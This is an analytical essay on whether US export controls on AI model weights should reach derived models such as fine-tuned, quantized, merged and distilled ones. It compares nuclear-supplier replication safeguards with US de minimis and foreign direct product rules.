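# Whether fine-tuned, distilled or quantized AI models inherit export controls on the weights they came from

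## Weights, derivatives and the export rules that might reach them

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical information go abroad or to foreign recipients. They developed around physical goods such as machine tools and reactor parts. Since 2025 the United States has tried to extend them to AI models, particularly their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) are the entire working model. Weights are an obvious target because anyone who copies the file has the model.

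People who have a model's weights usually modify them, by shrinking the file, training the model further or blending it with others. People who can only query the model can still train a new one on its answers. Each of these procedures produces a derivative, meaning any model made from an earlier one, its parent, whether or not it contains the parent's weights. A government that controls the export of the parent has to decide how to treat its derivatives, which is hard partly because the procedures differ so much.

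### How people make one model from another

A language model computes a probability for every token, a word or fragment of a word, that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six operations per weight per token of training text. A hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, spread over millions of processor-hours. This model is the parent in what follows.

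Fine-tuning continues the training process on new data, starting from the existing weights. It can change every weight, though most change only a little, and the resulting file is the same size. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens of medical records or computer code, for example, takes about one part in 150,000 of the computation used in the original training. The technique sets no limit on the amount of training, however. Continuing for another trillion tokens would take about 7 per cent of the original computation, and the term "fine-tuning" would then understate the extent of the work.

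An adapter gets a similar effect while leaving the parent's weights alone. Most of a language model's weights sit in large square or oblong tables. One table of 8,192 by 8,192 holds about 67 million numbers. In the commonest method, the maker of an adapter trains two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, and the computer adds their product to the big table whenever it runs the model. The two thin tables hold 262,144 numbers between them, about 0.4 per cent of the original. So the adapter is a small file with none of the parent's numbers in it, and it does nothing at all until somebody loads it with the parent. (Its maker can also fold it permanently into the parent's weights, and then it is simply a fine-tuned model.)

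Some companies that keep their weights secret sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends data and can then use the fine-tuned model, but never receives the original or fine-tuned weights. It is hard to name one "maker" of the fine-tuned model because the company runs the training while the customer decides what the model becomes.

Quantization involves little or no learning. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes (GB). Four bits allow only sixteen values per weight, but reduce the model to 35 GB, small enough for a single data-centre processor or a well-equipped desktop machine. Developers usually divide the weights into small blocks, choose a scale for each block, and round every weight to the nearest of the sixteen levels. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds about 2 GB. Nobody can recover the original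 weights exactly from the rounded ones, though each rounded weight is close to the original. Quantizing the whole model may take a few hours on one processor.

In pruning, the maker deletes the weights or whole layers that seem to contribute least and keeps the rest. This takes little compute but tends to damage the model, so the maker often retrains it afterward, which can take far more compute.

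Merging combines several models by arithmetic on their weights. If A and B are two fine-tuned versions of the same parent P, a merged model might have the weights P + a(A − P) + b(B − P), where a and b set how much of each change to keep. Merging requires no training and runs on an ordinary computer, but it generally works only among models with the same architecture and a shared ancestor. A merged model has several parents, possibly from different countries, and its maker may not know what went into each.

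Distillation differs from fine-tuning and quantization because the original model's weights need not be transferred. Instead, a "student" model is trained on a "teacher" model's answers to many questions. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly complained that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models this way, by systematically querying them.

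The computation needed for distillation depends on where the student starts. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so the 70-billion-weight teacher needs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations to write a billion tokens of answers. Training a student of 7 billion weights on them takes another 4.2 × 10¹⁹. The total is about 1/35,000 of the computation used to train the teacher. That is realistic if the student is already a competent model and only needs to pick up the teacher's skills, in which case it derives from one model through its weights and from another through its training data. A student that starts from random weights needs far more text. With a trillion tokens of answers, the total rises a thousandfold, to about 3 per cent of the teacher's training computation.

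A teacher model's probabilities contain more information than the text it generates. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.06 and "Melbourne" 0.02. These probabilities show how likely the teacher is to give each wrong answer as well as the right one, and a developer who can see them can train the student to match the whole distribution. The training minimises the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Commercial services seldom provide more than the few highest probabilities, if any, so in practice this kind of distillation is mostly available to people who have the teacher's weights, including developers making small versions of their own large models.

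The costs in the table are orders of magnitude for the imaginary parent above.

| Derivative | Does it contain the parent's numbers? | What its maker needed | Rough cost beside the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Yes, slightly shifted | The weights | One part in 100,000, up to several per cent |
| Adapter | No, but it works only with the parent | The weights | About two-thirds of fine-tuning on the same data |
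| Quantized model | Yes, rounded | The weights | A millionth or less |
| Pruned model | Yes, those that remain | The weights | A millionth or less for the cut; up to a few per cent with retraining |
| Merged model | Yes, blended with other models' | The weights of every model in the blend | Close to nothing |
| Student distilled from outputs | No | Access to outputs | One part in 35,000, up to a few per cent |
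| Student distilled from output probabilities | No | The probabilities, which usually means the weights | Much the same |

A rule based on whether a file contains the parent's weights would cover a quantized copy but not an adapter, even though the adapter is useless without the parent. A rule based on whether the maker had the parent's weights would cover the adapter but not most distilled students. People can also combine these procedures: three people who have never met could, in turn, fine-tune a student, merge it with another model and quantize the result.

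### What an export control attaches to

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. It does so under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology.

Whether someone needs permission depends on two questions. The first is whether BIS has jurisdiction over the item, which makes it "subject to the EAR". The second is whether the particular transaction needs a licence, which is BIS's authorisation to proceed. People often confuse the two, and the difference matters a good deal for AI models. Under BIS's *Part 736*, the chapter on prohibitions, a person may deal in items subject to the EAR without a licence unless the regulations require one.

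Under BIS's *Part 732*, whether an export needs a licence depends on five kinds of fact: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The Commerce Control List classifies items in numbered entries, each with technical specifications and reasons for control. An exporter matches the item to an entry and then looks up the destination on a chart of countries. Anything subject to the EAR that no entry describes is classed as EAR99. EAR99 items can go to most places without a licence, but the prohibitions on embargoed countries, barred recipients and forbidden uses still apply. BIS can also write to a single company to impose a licence requirement on an item, whether or not the control list has an entry for it.

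BIS's *Part 734* defines several kinds of transfer that the regulations cover. If an American company sends a file of weights to a server in Singapore, that is an export. If the recipient then sends the file to Vietnam, that is a re-export, and American rules still apply because US-origin items remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Passing the file to a new user within Singapore is an in-country transfer. Letting a Brazilian engineer in Seattle study the file may be a deemed export to Brazil, even if the company never sends the file anywhere, because releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

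The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine executes and people can hardly read. Weights are not easy to classify under this rule. They are unreadable, like object code, but the EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item (among other activities), and DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Defense Department reference page, lists models, formulae and tables among the forms technology can take. Harvard Law Review concludes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. On its reading, ordinary use releases nothing, because a person who types a question and gets a reply sees no weights, architecture or source code. If that is right, the deemed-export rule does not cover a model's replies, which are all that a distiller working from outputs needs.

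The re-export rules clearly cover the weights in the form in which the firm in Singapore received them. If the firm fine-tunes them before sending them on, the altered file could still be the American item, or it could be a foreign-made item with American content or a new item altogether. The EAR has provisions for foreign-made items that incorporate controlled US content or are the direct product of certain US technology, but BIS wrote them mostly with hardware, conventional software and engineering know-how in mind, and how well they fit a fine-tuned model is disputed.

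With few exceptions, "published" technology and software are not subject to the EAR. BIS defines the term as available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and its examples include posting on a website open to everyone. On the ordinary reading, a developer takes its weights outside the regulations by putting them online for anybody to download and pass on, but not by giving them to approved researchers on condition that they keep them private. According to the Harvard Law Review, the exclusion might also help a company whose model is widely used over the internet. That seems doubtful for the weights, since they stay on the company's servers and subscribers receive only answers.

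The exclusion is less absolute than people in the open-source world sometimes suppose. BIS still controls some published encryption software, and files ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun, after they are on the internet. It could in principle try something similar for weights, though it would face constitutional free-speech objections.

A derivative also does not obviously inherit its parent's published status. If an American company downloads a published model, fine-tunes it and keeps the result to itself, the result is unpublished. On a plain reading, the fine-tuned model is subject to the EAR even though its parent is not. Because no entry on the control list describes it, it would ordinarily be EAR99.

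As of December 2026, no control-list entry for model weights is in force. A January 2025 rule created one, 4E091, but was never enforced, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded that rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the entry. Commerce has, however, restricted named models by letter, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it lifted those restrictions on 30 June.

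### The question and three answers to it

When a government controls the export of a model's weights, should the control extend to models made from them? Suppose the 70-billion-weight model is under US export control, and two firms outside the United States make models from it. The first obtains the weights under licence, fine-tunes them, quantizes the result to 35 GB and wants to sell it to a buyer in a third country. The second has never had access to the weights, but it bought a billion tokens of the model's answers and trained a 7-billion-weight student model on them.

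One answer is that a derivative inherits the controls on its parent. The first firm needs a licence for its compressed model because the parent needed one, and if the rule were applied fully, the second firm would need one for its student model for the same reason. Officials would only have to establish where each model came from, not measure what it can do. The approach has precedents in nuclear trade and American export law. It is worth the trouble only if derivatives keep enough of the parent's capability, and it needs a cutoff after which descent no longer counts.

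Others would instead control who gets the weights and on what terms, who may query the model in bulk, and what people do with what they obtain. The first firm would answer for any breach of its licence and the second for how it got those billion tokens, but the files they produced would have no special status.

The remaining answer is to judge each model on its own. Officials would test the compressed model and the student, and control either one if it proved dangerous enough, as they would a model with no American origins. A weak student would not be controlled, even if its teacher was very capable.

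## The case for inheritance: nuclear safeguards on plants copied from transferred technology

A control on a model's weights achieves little if it doesn't cover slightly altered copies. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model needs an export licence, but the requirement covers only that exact file. Anyone who holds the file could quantize it in an afternoon and sell the result to a buyer who would never have got a licence for the original.

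Extending the parent model's controls to its derivatives closes that gap. It also has some basis in how people make derivatives. A firm that lightly fine-tunes a model adds almost nothing to the computation that went into training it, so nearly all of what made the parent worth controlling carries over from the parent. An official who knows where the file came from can therefore make a decent guess at what it can do without testing it. The guess gets worse as the maker adds more work of its own, and it is probably worst for a distilled model.

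Nuclear exporters faced this problem decades earlier. A state that cannot buy a whole plant might buy the components one by one, so in the version of their rules that appears in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2000), the exporters agreed that their controls "should not be defeated by the transfer of component parts". They also wrote an explicit rule of inheritance for cases where a state buys one plant and builds a second from the same drawings.

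### What the 1978 guidelines required

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a club of states that sell nuclear equipment on common terms. The group began meeting in London in 1975, after India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In January 1978 fifteen governments sent their agreed guidelines to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. The text is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978).

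The guidelines rely on IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In the guidelines, which are not a treaty, each government announced what it would demand of its customers. Those terms bind a customer only once it signs an agreement containing them.

Paragraph 6, the replication clause, covers plants for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, so either kind of plant can yield bomb material. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so a state that has it can produce plutonium without enriching uranium first. The clause does not cover ordinary power reactors, although they are on the NSG's "trigger list" of goods that suppliers should export only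 under safeguards.

The clause applies to plants "utilizing technology directly transferred by the supplier or derived from transferred facilities", or from their major critical components. A recipient can therefore come under it by getting the drawings, or by buying a finished plant and working out the design from it. "Technology" here means technical data in physical form that the supplying country has designated as important. It excludes data in published books and periodicals, and data available internationally "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS uses the same words to define published technology in the EAR.

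Before such a transfer, the supplier should get two promises from the recipient. The first is that safeguards will apply to any plant "of the same type" that the recipient builds during an agreed period. The second is that a safeguards agreement will always be in effect for plants that the recipient, or the supplier in consultation with it, identifies as using the transferred technology.

An annex defines "same type" by physical or chemical process.

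| Plant | Processes, each of them a separate type | Major critical component |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Gaseous diffusion; gas centrifuge; jet nozzle; vortex | Diffusion barrier; centrifuge assemblies; nozzle units; vortex units |
| Reprocessing | Solvent extraction | None listed |
| Heavy water | Exchange; electrolysis; hydrogen distillation | None listed |

Where the annex lists no critical component, a supplier that provides a significant fraction of the essential items, plus the know-how to build and run the plant, counts as having transferred the plant. The types are broad: if a state receives centrifuge technology, any centrifuge plant it later builds is of the same type, even if the design is wholly different. A gaseous-diffusion plant in that state is of a different type, but someone could still identify it as using the transferred technology if it did.

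The agreed period is at least 20 years. It starts when the transferred plant first operates or, if the supplier sent only technology, when the recipient's first plant of that type does. During the period, there is a "conclusive presumption" that any plant of the same type uses the transferred technology. In law, no evidence can overturn such a presumption. Suppose a state agrees to the minimum period and buys a centrifuge plant that starts up in 1980. Another that it starts in 1999 counts as a copy even if its engineers never looked at the first one. For one that it starts in 2001, somebody has to identify the transferred technology. Safeguards on the 1999 plant continue after the period ends, because the period limits only the presumption.

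The presumption was cleverly drafted. For two decades, it removed the need to decide whether one plant was derived from another, a hard question on which supplier and recipient have every reason to disagree. It would also bring some plants that were not copies under safeguards. That was tolerable because the recipient could still build and run a plant under the inherited conditions, which were to rule out explosive use, guard the site and let inspectors in.

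The recipient needed the supplier's consent to export a plant, or its critical components, derived from what it had received. The supplier also had to agree before any enrichment plant based on the technology could produce uranium enriched above 20 per cent.

Belgium, Japan and Switzerland, which were among the governments that issued the guidelines, each told the IAEA that they did not yet have the laws to carry out the technology-transfer rules in full.

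### Three agreements from the 1970s

Suppliers were already writing such terms into their deals before the guidelines became public. When the United States objected to a French sale to Pakistan in March 1976, French foreign minister Jean Sauvagnargues replied that the sale fitted the principles from the London meetings, according to *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976).

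West Germany's agreement with Brazil has the broadest clause. The IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976) applies a 20-year presumption to any installation that uses the same, or essentially the same, processes as the transferred technology. The clause covers making reactors and fuel as well as enrichment and reprocessing. The 20 years start with the notice to the IAEA describing the technology, whereas under the 1978 guidelines the period starts when a plant first operates. Since such plants can take many years to build, the presumption lasts much longer under the guidelines.

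Brazil had to notify the IAEA of any plant using German technology. If West Germany thought Brazil had missed one, it had to consult Brazil promptly, and the two governments had to report any disagreement to the agency. Whether a plant used German technology mattered a great deal because Brazil had no general duty to accept inspectors. Scowcroft, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, advised President Ford that Brazil had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and had been unwilling to commit to safeguards on all its nuclear plants. Brazil could therefore have run a plant without inspection if the technology was purely its own, but not if any of it came from Germany.

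The French agreement with Pakistan concerned a reprocessing plant. *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (IAEA, 1976) treats any plant in Pakistan that uses solvent extraction, the standard method of reprocessing, as based on French information if Pakistan designed, built or operated it within a certain period. The text doesn't specify the length of this period, which the two governments were to agree on and report to the IAEA. Unusually, if the agreement had lapsed and Pakistan then built a plant with French information, the agreement would come back into force at once.

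France's agreement with South Korea came first, in September 1975. It covered the items France supplied and others that South Korea made or used on the basis of French information (IAEA, *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 22 September 1975*). The clause became largely a backup within weeks, when South Korea's safeguards agreement under the NPT, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, entered into force on 14 November (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975*, 1976).

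South Korea gave up its French plant in early 1976 under American pressure. France never completed Pakistan's, and under President Mitterrand it agreed to pay 650 million francs in compensation, as credit towards French goods, according to a British diplomatic file, *Pages 238-240 from FCO 177-540* (2023). On the wording of the Pakistani agreement, plants copied from the French technology would still have inherited safeguards if the original plant were cancelled, because the duty attached to information as well as to the building. Still, the three agreements are much better evidence that a recipient will sign such a promise than that a supplier can enforce it when the recipient disagrees.

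### Material made in a safeguarded plant

The same agreements extend inheritance further for nuclear material than for plants. Pakistan promised not to use for weapons any material that it produced, processed or used with the French plant or French information, "including subsequent generations" of fissionable material. If Pakistan used the plant to separate plutonium from its own spent fuel, it would have to report the plutonium, and the IAEA would add it to an inventory. If Pakistan then used that plutonium as fuel in another reactor, the IAEA would list the reactor for as long as it held the fuel, along with any new plutonium it produced. There is no limit on the number of generations. Material leaves the inventory only on particular grounds, such as transfer to another country under safeguards or substitution of equivalent material.

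Claims can overlap because reactor operators mix uranium from several countries. Supply agreements usually divide the claims by proportion, since tracing individual atoms would be impossible. If 30 per cent of the uranium in a batch of fuel came from Australia and 70 per cent from Canada, the operator's accounts assign 30 per cent of the resulting plutonium to Australia's conditions and 70 per cent to Canada's. A claim can also cover the whole batch. If an American plant enriched all the uranium, American conditions apply to all of it, alongside the Australian and Canadian ones.

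The closest parallel among AI models is distillation from outputs, which uses the parent model's products to make something new, as Pakistan might have done with its plutonium. On the nuclear pattern, the student model would inherit the parent's controls, and so would any model distilled from the student. But nuclear safeguards follow only products that are dangerous in themselves, not the electricity a reactor makes or the goods that factories make with it. Most of a model's answers are more like electricity than plutonium, so a rule that followed every answer would cover a vast amount of harmless text.

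Proportional accounting works poorly for merged models. It works for uranium because thirty kilograms from one supplier remain thirty kilograms in the mixture, and an operator can set aside that amount to satisfy the supplier's conditions. Suppose a developer combines 30 per cent of the changes in one fine-tuned model with 70 per cent of those in another. The merged model could have all of the first model's skill at some dangerous task, or none of it, and the developer cannot set aside 30 per cent of the file to satisfy the conditions on the first model.

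Accounting also lets inspectors notice theft, since the plutonium that leaves a plant should match what went in, within measurement error. This method would not detect the copying of model weights, because copying leaves the original file unchanged.

### How the NSG stopped relying on descent

By 2000, the replication clause was almost unchanged, but other parts of the guidelines had become stricter. The definition of technology now included training and working knowledge as well as documents. More importantly, for agreements made after 3 April 1992, suppliers were to sell trigger-list items to states without nuclear weapons only if the buyer had accepted IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. The NSG allowed narrow exceptions, chiefly for the safety of existing plants.

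The following year the members removed the clause and its annex. Australia's notice of the change, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (2002), and Norway's, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of Norway* (2002), use the same words to describe its purpose, which was to align the text with NPT terminology and delete "obsolete" paragraphs. Neither government explained what had made the clause obsolete. It was probably the new condition of sale, because whose design a plant follows matters little if inspectors can check all of a country's nuclear material.

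Brazil's case fits this reading. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976* notes that an October 1998 protocol suspended safeguards under the agreement with West Germany. By then Brazil had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material through a separate agreement.

The members dropped the 20-year period, the conclusive presumption and the procedure for identifying copies, but kept the controls on passing derived plants to others. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) still requires the supplier's consent before a recipient transfers an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant "of the same type derived from items originally transferred". The 20 per cent limit still applies to enrichment plants based on supplied technology, although suppliers now "seek" a binding promise to observe it.

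The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2006) also brought back inheritance as a fallback condition for when a buyer's general safeguards agreement ends. The buyer must promise in advance to accept safeguards on what the supplier transferred and on anything produced in connection with the transfer. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the buyer refuses other checks, the supplier may ask for the return of both the transferred and the derived items.

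By 2016 the members were also trying to prevent customers from copying plants. Under the guidelines, suppliers of enrichment plants that use established technology should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring design and manufacturing know-how, and should seek terms that "do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". As of April 2024, the latest revision of these guidelines dated from October 2019, according to the IAEA's online index, *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*.

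This history complicates the use of the NSG as a precedent. The precedent supports inheritance when derived items cross a border, which would cover the firm that wants to sell its compressed model to a third country. For items that a recipient builds and uses at home, suppliers came to prefer checking everything, whatever its origin, and they withheld the means of copying where they could. Similar choices in AI policy would be to judge each model on its own and to control access to the parent model.

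### What a transfer of weights could reproduce

The recipient's consent would be fairly easy to replicate for AI weights. A government could license weights for export only if the recipient promised to treat every fine-tuned, quantized or merged version as controlled and to pass the same terms on to its own customers. The supplier could specify at the outset which files were covered, much as the NSG let the supplying country designate technology.

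However, a company's promise is narrower than a state's. Brazil's promise covered plants in Brazil no matter who built them, whereas a firm in Singapore cannot make promises for its competitors. To match the coverage of the nuclear safeguards, the exporting government would need a promise from the recipient's government, which would need some power over the country's developers.

The recipient would also need a reason to keep its word. The 1978 guidelines list ending nuclear transfers as a possible response to a violation, which is a serious threat to a country whose reactors need foreign fuel and parts. Model weights keep working without the supplier's help, so the supplier's leverage is mainly access to its next model. That might be enough while the supplier is well ahead, but it is much weaker if the recipient can get something nearly as good elsewhere. Suppliers who did not coordinate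 could also undercut one another, which is one reason the nuclear exporters formed a group.

A conclusive presumption for AI would be easy to write but hard to target accurately. The obvious counterpart to "same type" is "same architecture", so that for some years after the transfer, any model the recipient held with the parent's architecture would count as a derivative. Because unrelated language models often have nearly identical architectures, the rule would cover many that were not derived from the parent. It would also miss distilled models with a different architecture. A presumption confined to models that one licensed firm produces would be narrower, and it would spare officials some arguments about proof. Its fairness would depend on its consequences. A wrong presumption under the NSG clause meant inspections at a plant that should not have needed them, while under an export rule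 it could mean losing the right to sell a model abroad.

Most models derived from transferred weights are much harder to detect than plants copied from transferred nuclear technology. The NSG clause concerned a small number of industrial plants that took years to build, needed specialised parts and stayed where they were. Inspectors could visit them, and a supplier might notice an undeclared one before it opened. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model takes hours on processors that have many other uses, and the result can be in several countries the same day. Very large further training runs are a partial exception because they occupy a big data centre for some time. A recipient could agree to declare such runs and let somebody check the records, but that would leave out nearly all the derivatives that need little computing, including the quantized copy that makes the case for inheritance so persuasive.

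Safeguards that depend on a recipient's promise don't cover stolen technology. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his work for a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan enriched uranium with machines based on them. Pakistan's promises to France about reprocessing did not apply to those machines, and the Netherlands had no promise to invoke because it had made no transfer. Someone who steals model weights has likewise promised nothing. The same is roughly true of someone who distills a model from a billion tokens of answers collected through accounts under false names, although the company can enforce its terms of service if it can identify the customer. A government that wants its control to follow those models has to impose it without anyone's agreement, as the United States does for some foreign-made goods under its direct product rules.

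## The case for inheritance: US rules on direct products and incorporated software

The United States already applies its export rules to many products made abroad by foreign firms, with or without the consent of those firms or their governments. Such a product can be subject to the EAR because it contains controlled American content or because its maker used certain American technology or equipment. These are the two ways a derivative might inherit control under existing law. They matter only for derivatives made abroad, because BIS treats everything inside the United States as subject to the EAR, regardless of origin.

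### American content in a foreign product

Until March 1987, a foreign machine came under US rules if it contained any American part. According to BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008), the government then set minimum levels to ease a "major trade dispute" with allies, who had objected to US jurisdiction over goods with trivial American content. The resulting de minimis rule has also covered software and technology since 1996.

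The exporter divides the value of the controlled American content by the value of the foreign product. If the result is 25 per cent or less, the product is not subject to the EAR when it goes to most countries. The limit is 10 per cent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. For some content, any amount brings the product under the EAR. Examples are certain military components in goods bound for arms-embargoed countries, and technology for the hot sections of gas turbine engines when someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it.

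Only content that would itself need a licence for the product's destination counts as controlled. The exporter determines this from the control list and the country rules, ignoring restrictions on particular recipients and uses. Model weights currently have no control-list entry, so in most AI cases, such as a product bound for Vietnam, American weights ordinarily do not count. They could count in a product bound for a country under broad sanctions, because BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* treat even EAR99 items as controlled content for some of those destinations.

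When a foreign program incorporates a controlled American program, the American part counts towards the foreign program's percentage of controlled American content, like any other component. Software supplied with a machine counts towards the machine's percentage only if it is "bundled", meaning that its maker configured it for that machine and the seller ships the two together. BIS gives the example of a printer driver, which the customer installs on a computer and which may never be inside the printer.

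Software can be bundled in this sense only if it is EAR99 or controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter has to assess anything more tightly controlled on its own, so a robot's high price cannot dilute the control on a sensitive program inside it, though the high price of a foreign program that incorporates the same software can. BIS said it limited bundling because some software controlled for national-security or non-proliferation reasons can enhance equipment controlled for the same reasons.

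The rules are stricter for encryption. A foreign product containing American encryption software can use the percentages only if the EAR's licence exception for encryption covers the American component, in some cases after BIS has classified it, or if the component falls in a less controlled category. Published source code that meets BIS's conditions doesn't count. Foreign encryption technology that incorporates any amount of controlled American encryption technology is subject to the EAR. This makes sense if price is a poor measure of what encryption contributes, since a cheap component can provide all of a product's secrecy. Price has the same problem as a measure of what weights contribute, and the encryption rules are probably the closest model for a government that wants to control derivatives without relying on price.

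### What a fine-tuned model is worth

Suppose BIS listed the 70-billion-weight model as controlled software that needs a licence for Vietnam. A firm in Singapore obtains the weights under licence, fine-tunes them on legal documents and builds a contract-checking program around the result. The firm wants to sell the program in Vietnam and expects total sales of $20 million.

BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* tells the firm to value the American content at its fair market price where the firm makes the product, usually what it paid. If it paid $2 million for the weights, the American share is 10 per cent and the EAR do not apply to the program. If it paid $6 million, the share is 30 per cent and selling the same program to the same buyer needs a licence, even though the danger is the same.

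If the developer is the firm's parent company and provided the weights for free, the firm has to work out what an unrelated customer would have paid. Many developers never sell their best weights, so there may be no comparable price. The supplement then allows other reliable methods, including the cost of production and distribution. The original training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is about 4.4 million processor-hours, or $8.75 million at $2 an hour. But the developer might spread this cost over fifty customers, and the supplement has no rule for dividing the cost of a training run.

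| How the firm values the weights | Value | Share of $20 million in sales | Is the program subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low licence fee | $2 million | 10% | No |
| High licence fee | $6 million | 30% | Yes |
| Whole cost of the training run | $8.75 million | 44% | Yes |
| One-fiftieth of that cost | $175,000 | 0.9% | No |

The value of the finished program is also uncertain. For software, the firm may add an estimate of all future sales to the orders it already has, so a higher forecast lowers the percentage. The firm must keep records of its method, and it can rely on its projections only while they remain consistent with its documentation. These requirements discourage invented numbers, but an honest firm could still defend quite different percentages.

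The price of a physical component bears some relation to how much of it is in the product. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, and a developer may charge little for them to win customers. If the developer cut its fee from $6 million to $2 million, the contract checker would no longer be subject to the EAR, even though the model had not changed. The de minimis rule is a reasonable way to keep American jurisdiction from spreading to every product with an American part, but it is bad at identifying derivatives that have kept a dangerous capability.

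### Products made with American technology

The direct product rules can apply even when a foreign product contains nothing American. BIS defines a direct product as the "immediate product" that comes "directly" from using technology or software. It can be a physical object, a process or a service. For example, if a foreign factory makes a component from controlled American drawings, the component is the direct product of the drawings.

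If someone used controlled American technology to design a machine, the machine is a direct product of that technology, and some of the rules also cover what the machine makes. The machine only has to be a "major component" of the plant, and this requirement excludes little. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) says that any equipment involved in any stage of production, including testing equipment, is essential and therefore a major component.

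The original rule dates from May 1959, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022). Its modern version applies only when the American technology is controlled for national-security reasons, the foreign product is on the control list for the same reasons, and the product is going to a country of concern. BIS added similar rules for military items in 2013 and for satellites and other space items in 2014.

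In May 2020 BIS wrote a special rule for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Its stated aim was to "narrowly and strategically target" the company's supply of chips, as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Creates a Special "Direct Product" Rule for Huawei* (2020). That version focused on products made to Huawei's own designs. In August BIS broadened the rule to cover any foreign product, sensitive or not, made with certain American electronics, computing or telecommunications technology, if the seller knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal or will use the product in its own goods.

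*Out of Control*, a 2026 comment from the University of Chicago, describes a case against the disk-drive maker Seagate that involved every step of this chain. Seagate coated the surfaces of hard drives at a factory in Singapore, using machines designed with controlled American technology, and sold the drives to Huawei. The machines were legally in Singapore, and the drives were EAR99, so most customers could have bought them without a licence. The sale to Huawei was still unlawful without a licence because of how the drives had been made and who was buying them.

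The United States then used the method against Russia and, in October 2022, against China's advanced computing and supercomputer industry, as *What is FDPR and why is the US using it* (Lee and Nellis, 2022) reported. The advanced computing rule again limited the products covered, this time to specified chips, computers and related items. The later rules on chipmaking equipment can cover a foreign machine merely because it contains a chip from a plant that uses equipment based on American technology. They set no minimum percentage for the incorporated chip, which need not be American.

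This history is good evidence that BIS can, when it wants to, write a rule that extends controls from technology or software to what is derived from it, even through a very long chain. But each rule specifies the technology or software at the start of the chain, generally by its control-list entry. Weights have no entry, so none of the rules treats a parent model's weights as the controlled input.

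The Huawei rule may cover some foreign models because of the processors used to train them. If a data centre counts as a plant, as BIS assumed in its short-lived direct product rule for weights, a model trained abroad on processors made with listed American technology would come under the EAR when its maker sold it to Huawei. It would not matter which model, if any, it was derived from. This is an interpretation of the text, and the result would be strange for a rule written with chips in mind.

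### How the rules would treat each derivative

The table covers derivatives made abroad, on the assumption that BIS has listed the parent's weights as software and made them an input to a direct product rule. Neither is true today.

| Derivative | Does it incorporate the parent? | Is it a direct product of the parent? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized or pruned copy | Yes, if it is not simply the parent itself | Probably | Firm on incorporation |
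| Fine-tuned model | Yes | Probably | Fairly firm on incorporation; the percentage depends on price |
| Merged model | Yes, for each controlled parent | Probably | Fairly firm on incorporation; no obvious way to divide the value |
| Adapter shipped alone | Probably not | Probably | A reading |
| Student trained on output probabilities | No | Arguable | Firm on incorporation; otherwise a reading |
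| Student trained on text answers | No | Probably not | Firm on incorporation; otherwise a reading |

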